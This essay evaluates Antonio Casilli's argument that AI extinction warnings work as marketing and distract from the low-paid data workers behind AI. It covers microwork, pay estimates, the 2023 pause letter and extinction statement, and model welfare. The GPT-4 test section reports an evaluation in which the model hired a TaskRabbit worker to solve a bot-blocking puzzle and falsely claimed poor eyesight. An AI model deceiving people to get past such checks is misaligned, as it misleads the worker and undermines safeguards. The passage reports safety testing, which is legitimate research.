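# Antonio Casilli's critique of existential AI-risk narratives as distraction

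## Antonio Casilli and the warnings he criticises

Antonio Casilli is a sociologist who studies the low-paid workers who label AI training data, check AI systems' answers and moderate content. Since 2023 he has also criticised talk of existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He thinks such talk overstates what AI is and draws attention from harms happening now, above all those to the workers he studies. Other critics of the AI industry share this second objection (the "distraction argument"), but Casilli comes to it from the sociology of work.

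Casilli is a full professor of sociology at Télécom Paris, the telecommunications school of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, according to *Who I am*, a page on his website. He co-founded the International Network on Digital Labor and the research group DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor). In Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are “the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself”*, in August 2026, he said DiPLab's members had interviewed more than 4,000 data workers in over 30 countries. After books on social ties and privacy online, he published *En attendant les robots*, on the labour behind AI, in French in 2019. The University of Chicago Press published an updated English edition, *Waiting for Robots: The Hired Hands of Automation*, in January 2025.

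### Data work and the book's thesis

Data work is paid human work producing, labelling, checking or filtering the data that AI systems need. When clients split it into very small paid tasks, sociologists call it microwork. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) gives an example from France, where a platform asked people to mark the vegetables in photographs of salads. One of them, a 25-year-old who was unemployed and lived in the countryside, had to circle tomatoes and could not see why, thinking that everyone knows what a tomato is. A teacher who did the same job in her spare time also found it silly, though she worked out that somebody was building a nutrition app.

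The circle pairs the photograph with the answer a model should give for it, "tomato, here". The client gathers many of these pairs into a training set. A learning algorithm then searches for a function from pictures to answers that reproduces what the workers marked, and developers test the result on pictures from outside the training set. If it does well, the trained model can find the tomatoes in a customer's lunch without anyone circling them. Nobody has written a rule for what a tomato looks like, so the model learns only from the circles, and careless circles make it worse. Prices depend on the precision the client wants. Tubaro and colleagues put them at one or two cents for sorting an image into a category, under ten cents for a box around an object and a few dollars for a pixel-exact outline.

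Human work continues after training. Another of their interviewees spent six months listening to clips of people talking to a virtual assistant, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, and correcting its transcripts so that engineers could improve it. Sometimes there is no model at all. The book's Spanish edition, *Esperando a los robots* (Traficantes de Sueños), opens with a start-up founder admitting that nobody ever developed the AI he advertises, and that his software forwards customers' requests to people in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar.

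Casilli uses material like this to argue that AI needs human labour now and will go on needing it, and that companies keep this labour out of sight, which makes automation look more complete than it is. In *My New Book 'Waiting for Robots' Is Out Now*, Casilli (2025) called the idea that AI will replace human workers a "prevalent myth". *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots* (Lamoureux, 2025), a review of the English edition, explained that he would rather ask how AI degrades and deskills existing jobs.

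The book's central term, "digital labor", is much broader than data work. It includes the work of Uber drivers and the unpaid activity of social media users. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2024) even counts solving the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots, because the answers help train image recognition. Nearly everyone online does digital labor in this sense, but far fewer people do data work, and those data workers matter most for the argument about extinction.

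The thesis is part description and part forecast, and the forecast is the shakier part. Tubaro and colleagues concluded that AI production has a lasting need for microwork, on the strength of fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018 and of the appetite that machine learning then had for labelled examples. They were open about not testing hypotheses in the strict sense. One supporting step has aged: they thought that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, would suit only special domains such as games, and by 2024 Casilli himself was listing ChatGPT among its products. (Some of that training uses human ratings, so the change does not simply count against him.)

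The claim that replacement is a myth is also a forecast, and researchers have begun to test it. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, helped to build the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many real freelance projects an AI agent can complete to a professional's standard. The best agent completed only 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, though the center already saw signs of steady improvement. Even a high score would not prove mass unemployment, and a system that can do a freelancer's job may still depend on a great deal of hidden labelling. But the fieldwork mainly addresses whether AI depends on human workers, which is a separate question from whether it will replace them.

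### The warnings of 2023 and 2025

The warnings that Casilli criticises came in quick succession in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first was the pause letter, an open letter from a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It is dated 22 March, and Perrigo (2023) covered it on 29 March in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*.

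The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

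Their main reason was that laboratories were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody, including the makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The signatories then asked whether to let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", to develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilisation. They wrote that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions.

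Extinction was therefore only part of the letter's concern, and the word does not appear in it. Several of the proposed remedies (a dedicated regulator, audits, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm) would suit a reader with no interest in runaway machines. The letter mentions jobs that AI may take away, but not the people who do data work. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

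On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner whom journalists call the godfather of AI, announced that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He denied leaving in order to attack Google and said it had "acted very responsibly".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May that governments would have to intervene to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he proposed licences and tests before release, labelling, a new agency and some form of global coordination. He took much the same message to 17 cities on four continents. The New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*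 reports that he sought out lawmakers, whereas earlier technology executives had to be threatened with subpoenas, and that he met Emmanuel Macron, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen within a few weeks. Quartz took the tour as a sign that he was determined to shape the debate on regulation. MLex's *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* records that AI experts at a meeting of US and EU leaders on 30 and 31 May voiced concern about his warnings of catastrophic change.

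His support for strict rules did not last. Fortune (2025) compared his 2023 testimony with his return to the Senate two years later, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He may never have meant what he said in 2023, or he may have changed his mind or adapted to a Congress with different priorities.

The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence that proposed no policy, its signatories declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the preamble, the organisers explained that they hoped to open up discussion because people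 found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

The Center for AI Safety also anticipated something like the distraction argument. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it called it crucial to address the harm AI is already doing around the world. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, but did not include pay and conditions in data work.

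The latest of these appeals concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the web version of the institute's announcement, sets a somewhat lower bar than the usual definition, describing superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Its list of dangers starts with economic displacement and disempowerment, continues with lost civil liberties and national security, and ends with extinction.

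Bengio and Hinton signed again, this time alongside people from well outside computer science, including Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 signatures within the month, according to its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and later showed 134,015. Some readers objected that nobody had explained how a ban would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, defenders answered that a statement of consensus can prompt others to work out the details.

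### Extinction without longtermism

Many critics connect these warnings with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions made now. In one unfriendly example, a photo caption in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* said that longtermists think people must do whatever is necessary to reach a "techno-utopia", a description few longtermists would accept.

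Fear of extinction does not require longtermism, though. About eight billion people are alive today, so if the chance of extinction in the coming decades were 1%, the expected toll would be some 80 million of them, even without counting future generations. People who have never heard of longtermism want to prevent nuclear war for this sort of reason.

Longtermism raises the stakes of extinction by counting all the generations that would never exist. A longtermist can therefore think even a tiny probability of extinction worth enormous effort to prevent, while someone who cares only about people now alive would need a larger probability or a nearer date to agree. But a longtermist may also think extinction from AI very unlikely and worry about something else.

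Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2025 call, but he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he was "not aligned with many of the things" written under the heading of long-termism. He based his case for slowing down on collective well-being and on a comparison with chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars, which governments already regulate. Even a good objection to longtermism therefore doesn't answer his reasons for signing.

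### Two claims that need different evidence

ICS-ULisboa, the University of Lisbon's social science institute, published the abstract of a lecture in which Casilli addressed this campaign. He recalled that ChatGPT's makers had spent weeks urging "effective regulation" on policymakers, and asked why influential people in the technology sector endorse it. He proposed to use the regulation of data annotation to show that the intense focus on "existential risks to humanity" often obscures more pressing concerns, including privacy violations, discrimination and the rise of authoritarianism.

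Casilli's criticism combines two claims. The marketing claim is that alarming forecasts advertise AI, because an executive who warns that his product might end civilisation is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. The displacement claim is that such forecasts use up attention and political effort that would otherwise go to present harms. Testing the marketing claim requires looking at who makes the forecasts and what they gain. The displacement claim is harder to establish, because it requires comparing what newspapers, funders and legislators did with what they would have done without the warnings.

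Either claim could be true without the other. Even if every warning were sincere and brought the speaker nothing, legislators might still spend their hearings on extinction and never get to the wages of content moderators in Nairobi. The forecasts could also be pure advertising and displace nothing, if labour inspectors and data-protection authorities carried on exactly as before. And both claims could be true while the danger was real, since a company can profit from an accurate warning.

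Casilli's target also varies between texts. He sometimes criticises warnings of extinction, sometimes warnings of mass job loss, and sometimes model welfare, the research on whether AI models have interests that deserve moral consideration. We can learn little about Hinton's motives for leaving Google from evidence that executives exaggerate how many jobs AI will destroy.

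## The claim that alarming forecasts sell AI and hide the people behind it

Casilli first applied the marketing claim to forecasts of job losses. On 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told his blog's readers not to panic, because the model would not steal their jobs but would recruit a crowd of underpaid pieceworkers. Over the following year he developed this into a broader argument. In his account, a company or researchers on its payroll announce that a new product will have some drastic effect, and journalists repeat the announcement, often as a threat. Readers, some of them investors, conclude that the product must be very powerful and must run by itself, so nobody has much reason to ask who labelled its data or what they earned.

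### The Domani article

Casilli (2023) gave the fullest early version of this claim in *Artificial intelligence doesn’t destroy jobs, it precarizes them*. The Italian newspaper Domani published the article on 24 March, before the pause letter made the news, and it does not mention extinction. Casilli criticised "GPTs are GPTs", a study of how language models might affect the labour market. Three of its four authors worked for OpenAI. According to Casilli, the study estimated that 80% of the workforce could be exposed to such models, and that half of all tasks could change dramatically for some workers.

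He called the study "largely a marketing tool" for getting OpenAI into the media. He wrote that every OpenAI launch sets off a debate about the threat to journalists, illustrators and teachers, and that text, images and training are what OpenAI sells. A headline about illustrators losing their jobs therefore also advertises OpenAI's products to the people who pay illustrators. He also objected to the method, which relied on opaque data and used a GPT to analyse the effects of GPTs. Most of all, he objected to dividing a job into tasks. A hospital does not dismiss a nurse because a chatbot can help with the forms, which are only one of her ten tasks. Her job changes, and her employer may well use the time saved to give her more to do for the same pay.

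The nurse example is a good answer to anyone who reads "exposed" as "unemployed", but a weaker one to the study, which even in Casilli's summary was about exposure and changing tasks. He was similarly loose with the older work he compared it to, by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. He wrote that in 2013 they had predicted the destruction of 47% of jobs by 2030. Laheurte (2023), who interviewed Casilli for the French outlet LVSL a few weeks later, described the same figure as the share of jobs that could be automated. The survival of those jobs does not refute a claim about what machines could do.

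The comparison also weakens the marketing claim. Frey and Osborne were not selling AI, and their figure was just as alarming. *The myth of automation*, WageIndicator's 2025 interview with Casilli, mentions Thomas Mortimer, who also had no AI to sell when he wrote in 1801 about a machine that could make human labour almost entirely unnecessary. People with nothing to sell predict the end of work fairly regularly, so OpenAI's researchers may also have had ordinary academic reasons for their forecast. Their employer is a good reason to check their figures, and it no doubt welcomed the publicity, but neither fact explains why they wrote the paper.

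Casilli gave Laheurte a stronger version of the argument. He said that forecasts of mass replacement are addressed mainly to investors, whose imagination needs constant feeding, and to workers whom employers want to discipline. Telling people that a robot could do their job implies that the job takes no talent. This works whatever the forecaster's motives were, because a manager can cite an Oxford study to the staff as easily as an OpenAI one. In his handbook chapter on digital labor, Casilli added that some layoffs blamed on generative AI probably came from platforms' need to turn a profit.

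### The GPT-4 test

In the same article, Casilli retold a story from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's account of the model's risks and testing. In his version, GPT-4 "escaped its controllers" and attempted a cyberattack on a website. A puzzle designed to keep out bots blocked it, so it hired a pieceworker through an on-demand platform to solve the puzzle.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* does mention the pieceworker, but its account of the test includes no escape and no attack on a website. OpenAI had given an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, early access to GPT-4 to test whether it could copy itself and gather resources on its own. In one exercise, the model had to get a person to solve a puzzle through the odd-job platform TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The testers nevertheless found it "ineffective"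 at replicating autonomously. They had not lost control of it either. ARC Evals' later and fuller description, *The TaskRabbit example*, explains that they set the task, supplied the account and the money, browsed the web on the model's behalf and gave it a hint when it got stuck.

News outlets told the story in much the same way. Futurism's *No, I’m not a robot. I have a vision impairment* presented it as a terrifying example of an algorithm "being able to escape human control", and The Independent's *No, I’m not a robot* led with the trick played on the worker. Casilli may have picked up the idea of an escape from coverage like this, but it is still awkward in an article about how exaggeration sells AI.

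It also fits badly with the first step of his argument, because OpenAI was the sober party here. Its own conclusion was that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself, and journalists supplied most of the drama. (OpenAI did choose the anecdote, and it admits in the card that it "cherry picked" its examples to illustrate safety concerns. A finding of ineffectiveness was never going to travel as far as a chatbot lying about its eyesight.)

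Casilli wanted to show that the software got stuck and needed a gig worker to do a visual task for it. The system card supports this point, which doesn't depend on the escape.

### Fear-based marketing and criti-hype

He made the marketing claim most bluntly the following winter, in *An Extensive Interview in the Portuguese Weekly Magazine Expresso* (Casilli, 2024), published on 7 January. The introduction, by the journalist Luciana Leiderfarb, mentions the "end-of-the-world marketing" that companies propagate, but this is not a quotation from Casilli. When she asked him whether it was alarmist to say that ChatGPT would replace journalists, he said maybe, and added that whenever such a tool is launched, part of the campaign "is based on pure terror". He called this "fear-based marketing", in which the maker has to show that the tool is so impactful that it can even be dangerous.

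Casilli was talking about the danger to journalists, teachers and other people whose work competes with the product. In the same interview he complained that investors and the media greet each new system as a step towards artificial general intelligence, but he did not mention extinction. Quoting "pure terror" as his verdict on extinction warnings takes the phrase out of context.

The marketing argument works better for forecasts of job loss than for forecasts of extinction. An employer who hears that a program can replace copywriters learns something useful about the program. If she hears that its successors might kill everyone, she learns at most that the technology is powerful, and so does her government, which may decide to restrict it. An extinction warning could still attract investors or talented staff, but it is much riskier as advertising, and anyone who calls it advertising has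 to argue for that separately.

A related idea is criti-hype, criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated claims and so helps to advertise it. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, credits the term to the technology scholar Lee Vinsel and applies it to the pause letter and its press coverage. According to the essay, the signatories' warnings about minds that might outnumber and replace us encouraged readers to see a text generator as the forerunner of such minds. A sincere critic with nothing to sell can also produce criti-hype, and Casilli's escaping GPT-4 is a small example.

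Ruggiero uses the word differently. In *Non comprende ciò che dice*, a review of the Italian book *Critica di ChatGPT*, he describes criti-hype as the rhetorical use of AI's risks to gain visibility, funding or political influence. He reports that the book draws on Casilli at this point, for his view that apocalyptic studies of the future of work treat human skills as computable functions. Under Ruggiero's definition, a charge of criti-hype needs evidence about motives. Vinsel's requires only that the technology cannot do what the critic fears, so whether the charge holds depends on how capable AI turns out to be.

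### How the workers disappear from view

Casilli told Expresso that the French word *invisibilisé* suits data workers because it implies that somebody made an effort to hide them. He described one way this happens in *Je weiter der Ausbau der künstlichen Intelligenz voranschreitet* (Casilli and Kill, 2024), an interview that the German site Soziopolis published on 24 January. Someone who had worked on a voice assistant for Microsoft explained the chain of contracts to Casilli's team. Microsoft had approached a Chinese platform, which turned to a Japanese recruitment platform. The Japanese platform passed the job to its subcontractor in Spain, which had contracts with workers in France. Confidentiality clauses often forbid people at the end of such a chain to discuss their work. Most work from home, so the public never meets them, unlike delivery riders.

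This is convincing, but it doesn't depend on alarming forecasts, and the link from hype to invisibility is the least supported step in Casilli's argument. Long supply chains and secrecy clauses would hide the workers just as well if every AI company advertised modestly, and Casilli had described the hidden labour in his book three years before ChatGPT existed. The excitement over ChatGPT may have helped to expose that labour. TIME published its investigation of the Kenyan workers behind the chatbot within two months of the launch, and Casilli's site lists several interviews and articles from 2023, many prompted by ChatGPT, in which he discussed data workers.

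### What the workers earn and how many there are

The best-known figure in Casilli's articles comes from Billy Perrigo's TIME investigation, which found that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI had engaged them through Sama, an outsourcing company. Casilli gave the figure correctly in Domani but told Laheurte it was $1 an hour. The finding concerns one contractor, so it cannot represent the whole trade. Casilli himself told Kill that moderators who sift violent and pornographic material face the greatest psychological risk but do not represent microwork in general. For microwork overall, he cites colleagues at Oxford, who put average pay at $2 an hour at most.

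His own team's fieldwork gives a more varied picture. He told Kill that microwork in France and Germany is usually a sideline that brings in up to a few hundred euros a month. Established firms in Madagascar paid up to 90 or 100 euros a month, slightly less than the average wage there and too little to live on in the capital. Venezuelans who had another income could double it with tasks worth a few cents each, and some families worked in scheduled shifts through the day, split between a father, a daughter and a grandmother. He conceded that such earnings are not bad by national standards, but took this as a measure of how poor the alternatives are. He told Expresso that a wall chart in one house in Madagascar showed what workers would earn for meeting each target, in beans, and that some of them said the company did pay them this way.

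The head counts are much less reliable. In September 2023, the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Rong and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many people do online gig work, while acknowledging that no reliable data existed. Web scraping and traffic data from gig platforms gave 154 million registered workers, while an experimental web survey in 17 countries gave 435 million. Casilli (2023) questioned the higher figure in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, pointing out that the category includes freelancing as well as microtasks.

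By the time of the Expresso interview, Casilli was using the 435 million figure himself. He allowed for "a margin of error" but left out the lower estimate, and he described the figure as people working on platforms "to generate this data". That is a mistake, because the figure covers all online gig workers, including translators and web designers who find clients online and may never label anything for an AI company. In an article for the French newspaper Libération on 1 November 2023, he had credited AI's advances to at least 150 million people. This looks like the World Bank's lower estimate rounded down. If so, it also includes gig workers who may do no data work, and the number of data workers remains unknown.

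His other main source from that year is *Microtrabalho no Brasil*, a report on Brazilian microworkers that the research centre LATRAPS published with DiPLab on 19 June. Casilli (2023) drew on it in *An Army of Precarious AI Workers*, written for the newspaper Il Manifesto. He described a workforce mostly between 20 and 30 years old, often better educated than their compatriots and stuck in short, badly paid tasks. But he was outlining microwork worldwide, including in Venezuela and Madagascar, and his summary gave no sample size or pay figures. The summary is better evidence of who does this work than of how many people do it.

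### Whether more AI means more human work

Kill's interview takes its title from Casilli's boldest thesis, that the need for human labour grows as AI advances. In the text, Casilli refers to the advancing *use* of AI. The difference matters because AI can spread without improving, and it can improve in ways that save labour.

Suppose ten companies each need 1,000 hours of human checking for an AI product, or 10,000 hours in all. Better models then cut the need to 400 hours per product, but fifty companies now sell one, so the total doubles to 20,000 hours. A sociologist doing fieldwork would meet more data workers every year and might reasonably conclude that AI was growing more dependent on them, even though each product needs less than half as much human work as before. If only fifteen companies sold such a product, the total would have fallen to 6,000 hours.

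Casilli's interviews and questionnaires cannot show whether AI developers are using more or less data work. That would require the hours they pay for each year, up to 2025 and 2026. The World Bank found that demand for online gig work rose 41% between 2016 and early 2023, according to The Star's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* (2023), but that figure covers gig work of every kind and stops just as chatbots took off. Casilli has since kept to his position, telling WageIndicator in 2025 that AI will remain dependent on cheap human labour. *The micro-workers behind artificial intelligence* (Torres-Cierpe, Tubaro and Casilli, 2026) calls these workers an essential and largely overlooked part of AI's value chain, though their numbers could fall even if they remain essential.

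The reason Casilli gave Kill was that AI systems cannot train and check themselves, whatever the industry promises. This was too strong even in 2023. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card that it had used GPT-4, alongside human evaluators, to look for made-up statements in the model's answers. And when Casilli mocked "GPTs are GPTs" for using a GPT in its analysis, he was complaining about a model doing work that researchers might otherwise have given to people. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Beware the Hype* (2023), data annotators responded to reports that ChatGPT had replaced them by arguing that their job requires judgment and goes well beyond assigning categories. They have an interest in saying so, but they also know the work. Perhaps the most likely outcome is that models take over the easy labels while people keep the hard ones, which could mean more or fewer paid hours.

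Casilli's scepticism about replacement has held up less well. He told Expresso that ChatGPT was no more than "a text management tool, an auto-fill tool", and he hoped that time would show such tools to be "not so revolutionary". In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 still fails most projects, but the increase is hard to reconcile with his description of an autofill tool.

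The result also affects Casilli's head count, because the World Bank's 435 million workers include freelancers who take on projects like those in the index. If agents take over some of their work, AI will reduce part of the workforce that he cited as proof of how much labour AI needs.

### Why dependence on people shows neither weakness nor safety

Casilli often argues that because people had to train an AI system, it can't be as clever as its makers claim. Sometimes this is right. He told Kill that people made or assisted about 40% of the calls by Google Duplex, a service launched in 2018 to phone restaurants and book tables for its users. Those calls would have failed without the workers, so in this case the hidden labour does show that the software was less capable than advertised.

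Training is different because once people have rated a model's answers and the developer has adjusted the model to match, it keeps what it gained without further work from the raters. Surgeons need years of teaching from other people, and nobody takes this as evidence that they can't operate. The amount of labour that went into a system shows what it cost to make and who deserves a share of the proceeds, but one has to test the system to learn what it can do. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues more broadly that talk of hype mixes technical questions with social and economic ones and risks obscuring both. A model could be as powerful as its maker claims and still depend on Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour.

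Depending on human workers doesn't make a system safe either. The Kenyan workers' job was to make ChatGPT less toxic, so part of its safety rested on the judgment of people on very low pay, which is worrying. In the GPT-4 test, needing a human did hold the model back. ARC Evals reported that the last puzzle had timed out by the time the model returned with the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the run there. But the worker had done everything the model asked, even after wondering whether the customer was a robot. A program that cannot see a puzzle or carry a parcel can still get further, if slowly, by hiring one of the thousands of people online who will do such tasks for a few dollars.

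## The claim that extinction warnings draw attention and rules away from workers

Casilli does not seem to have published a direct reply to the pause letter, although he gave several interviews in the weeks after it came out. He spent that spring talking about data work and privacy. He explicitly criticized the extinction warnings in a lecture in Lisbon in November 2023, and in 2025 he extended the same reasoning to model welfare.

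### What he said after the pause letter

Casilli is a fellow of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society in Turin, whose mailing list began discussing the Future of Life Institute's letter on 29 March. Two days later, Daniela Tafani of the University of Pisa made the distraction argument forcefully on the list. She complained that the signatories talked about phantom future risks as if they had not noticed the real damage done by exploiting people, data and natural resources. Marco Calamari answered that he had signed despite his reservations, because there were few such initiatives and a divided camp was bound to lose. Tafani replied that the letter would take the place of real legal action. Casilli took no part in the exchange, although his fellowship makes it easy to attribute Tafani's argument to him.

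His own message to the list, on 1 April, was about the Italian data protection authority, which had just acted against ChatGPT. One of its objections was to OpenAI's use of personal data for training. In *ChatGPT, il Garante e il digital labor*, Casilli (2023) called this an original reason for acting and argued that privacy law also defends the rights of the "click workers", paid or unpaid, who make AI possible. He wrote to announce an interview on the subject with Roberto Ciccarelli in that day's Il Manifesto.

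On 11 April Casilli joined a thread about a reply to the pause letter. In that reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2023) wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. This is close to Casilli's own position, but he wrote only to correct another member's reading of "stochastic parrots", the name their well-known earlier paper had given to language models. He explained that the phrase refers to a program that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning.

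Casilli's website lists two more appearances from those days (Casilli, 2023). He appeared at the French Senate on 6 April, about a bill on algorithmic management, and in the geopolitics journal Le Grand Continent on 7 April, in a series on AI and power. He presents neither as a response to the letter.

In May 2023, Casilli told the Swiss site Heidi.news that people were debating which jobs AI might abolish, when the first question was how much human labour still goes into making it (*ChatGPT and Labor Precarization*). He had met workers in Madagascar who pretended to be an intelligent camera, watching footage from French supermarkets and reporting thefts themselves. The pause letter mentions work only as something AI may take away, so it leaves out workers like these.

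He came closest to the letter's main theme in June, three weeks after the extinction statement, when Libération interviewed him about "AI anxiety". In *What is 'AI Anxiety'?*, Casilli (2023) summarised his argument that panic about AI isn't spontaneous, and that AI producers often spread alarming stories themselves to make the technology seem almost magical and beyond human control. He added that OpenAI wanted to beat its competitors, not to dismantle the workforce or humanity.

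Few signatories of the pause letter would have disagreed with that last point. They were worried about a race between laboratories, and a company trying to win a race can do great harm without intending any. They saw the commercial motive, which Casilli offered as a reason for calm, as the source of the danger.

(He had been ruder about the ambition itself. In February, a month before Elon Musk signed the letter, Casilli (2023), in *Il lavoro sporco di ChatGPT*, wrote that only rich "sociopaths" like Musk and Jeff Bezos would really want artificial general intelligence.)

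### The Lisbon lecture

Casilli addressed the extinction warnings directly on 9 November 2023, when he opened the academic year at the University of Lisbon's social science institute. His abstract, *"Effective regulation" and the real risks of AI*, starts with Hinton leaving Google "to pursue a career as a public speaker", a rather sour description, given that Hinton said he wanted to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Casilli accepted that regulation could restrain an industry that likes to "move fast and break things", but he asked what made the rules Altman wanted "effective" and why the industry favoured them.

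Casilli left these as questions in the abstract and in his later summary, but his choice of examples suggests an answer. In *Effective Regulation and the Real Risks of AI*, he afterwards described his subject as the regulation of data, labour and raw materials, and said he had tried to "refocus the sense of threat" that prophecies of extinction produce.

The licences, tests and labels that Altman proposed to the Senate all apply to a finished model. OpenAI could pass every test without disclosing what its contractors' staff earned or where the metal in its chips was mined. A rule about the supply chain would raise its costs immediately. Casilli may have meant that executives endorse rules against future dangers because those rules don't affect how they make AI now.

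This plausibly describes what executives prefer, but it is less convincing about the effect of extinction warnings. Executives in clothing and mining don't usually volunteer for labour rules either, and they have no extinction risk to talk about instead. Altman might have kept quiet about contractors' wages even if nobody had suggested that AI could kill people.

Casilli's list of obscured harms includes privacy violations, discrimination and authoritarianism but not data workers' pay and conditions, although he used their industry as his case. Many countries have laws, regulators and campaigners dedicated to privacy and discrimination, but people who label data for a subcontractor in Antananarivo have very little of that support. Evidence that privacy stayed on the agenda in 2023 would therefore not show whether the workers had lost attention.

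### The three measures for data workers

Eight days before the lecture, Casilli and a group of lawyers had set out the rules they wanted in *IA : trois mesures urgentes pour protéger les travailleurs de la donnée*, published in Libération. They argued that AI is one more global supply chain. Colombians employed by the French company Teleperformance moderate TikTok, and workers in Madagascar, hired through subcontractors for Capgemini, help find undeclared swimming pools in France. Governments already have tools for such supply chains, including the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights.

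The first measure would make producers, importers and professional users of AI accountable for the social conditions in which it was made. Casilli and the lawyers suggested writing this into the European Union's AI Act, which was then under negotiation. They also wanted companies to look for human rights risks along their supply chains and reduce them, and governments to make sure victims could go to court. France already had a duty of vigilance law that might serve this purpose. It requires parent companies and firms that commission work to prevent serious abuses among their suppliers, and it gives French unions standing to sue.

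Under such rules, a large French supermarket chain that bought the "intelligent" camera would have to find out who was watching the footage and under what working conditions. If it didn't, a union in Paris could take it to court on behalf of people in Madagascar. This would be a considerable change, because a company buying through a chain of contracts doesn't otherwise have to know who does the work.

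None of it would require anyone to stop worrying about extinction, which the article does not mention. Casilli and the lawyers complained of a different imbalance. They wrote that the public feared for jobs in rich countries and that legislators were rightly concerned with the people who use AI or are subject to its decisions, but that nobody showed the same concern for the workers who make it. They also cited the Fairwork project at Oxford, which had found that conditions on microwork platforms had been getting worse since 2021. The warnings of 2023 cannot have started that decline. They also cannot explain why the AI Act left data workers out, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared.

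### Model welfare and the rights of sneakers

Casilli made a similar argument about model welfare on 15 September 2025, in *The Rank Hypocrisy of "AI Welfare"*. He was responding to a Wired article that, in his description, asked whether AI should have the right to strike and join unions. He called model welfare a "red herring" and wrote that companies that had spent years obstructing unions were now paying people to discuss the rights of machines. He compared this to Nike asking the public to overlook sweatshop workers and think about "the rights of sneakers". He was writing partly from experience, because lawyers and police had harassed his team while they were making a documentary in Kenya, to stop them from talking to union leaders.

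Some of Casilli's factual claims are wrong. He wrote that *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper, was written mostly by people with connections to a nonprofit called Eleos AI, and that its lead author now runs the welfare programme for Anthropic's model Claude. The paper has ten authors. Three of them, Robert Long, Kathleen Finlinson and Kyle Fish, came from Eleos, and a fourth, Patrick Butlin, joined it later. The others included Jeff Sebo and David Chalmers of New York University and Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics. Fish went to Anthropic to work on model welfare, but he is listed fifth, and Long and Sebo led the paper.

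Casilli was right that Eleos has ties to Anthropic. Besides Fish's move, Eleos assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025. But Casilli also called Eleos a "Trojan horse nonprofit" with a sizeable for-profit branch like OpenAI's. He did not name the branch or say what it sells. Eleos presents itself as a nonprofit research organisation, so this charge needs evidence.

He also misread the paper's argument. In his summary, anyone who does not treat language models as living, feeling beings is no better than someone who harms animals. Long, Sebo and their colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or capable of robust agency in the near future, and that companies should therefore acknowledge the question, assess their systems and prepare policies. They did not say that present models have feelings.

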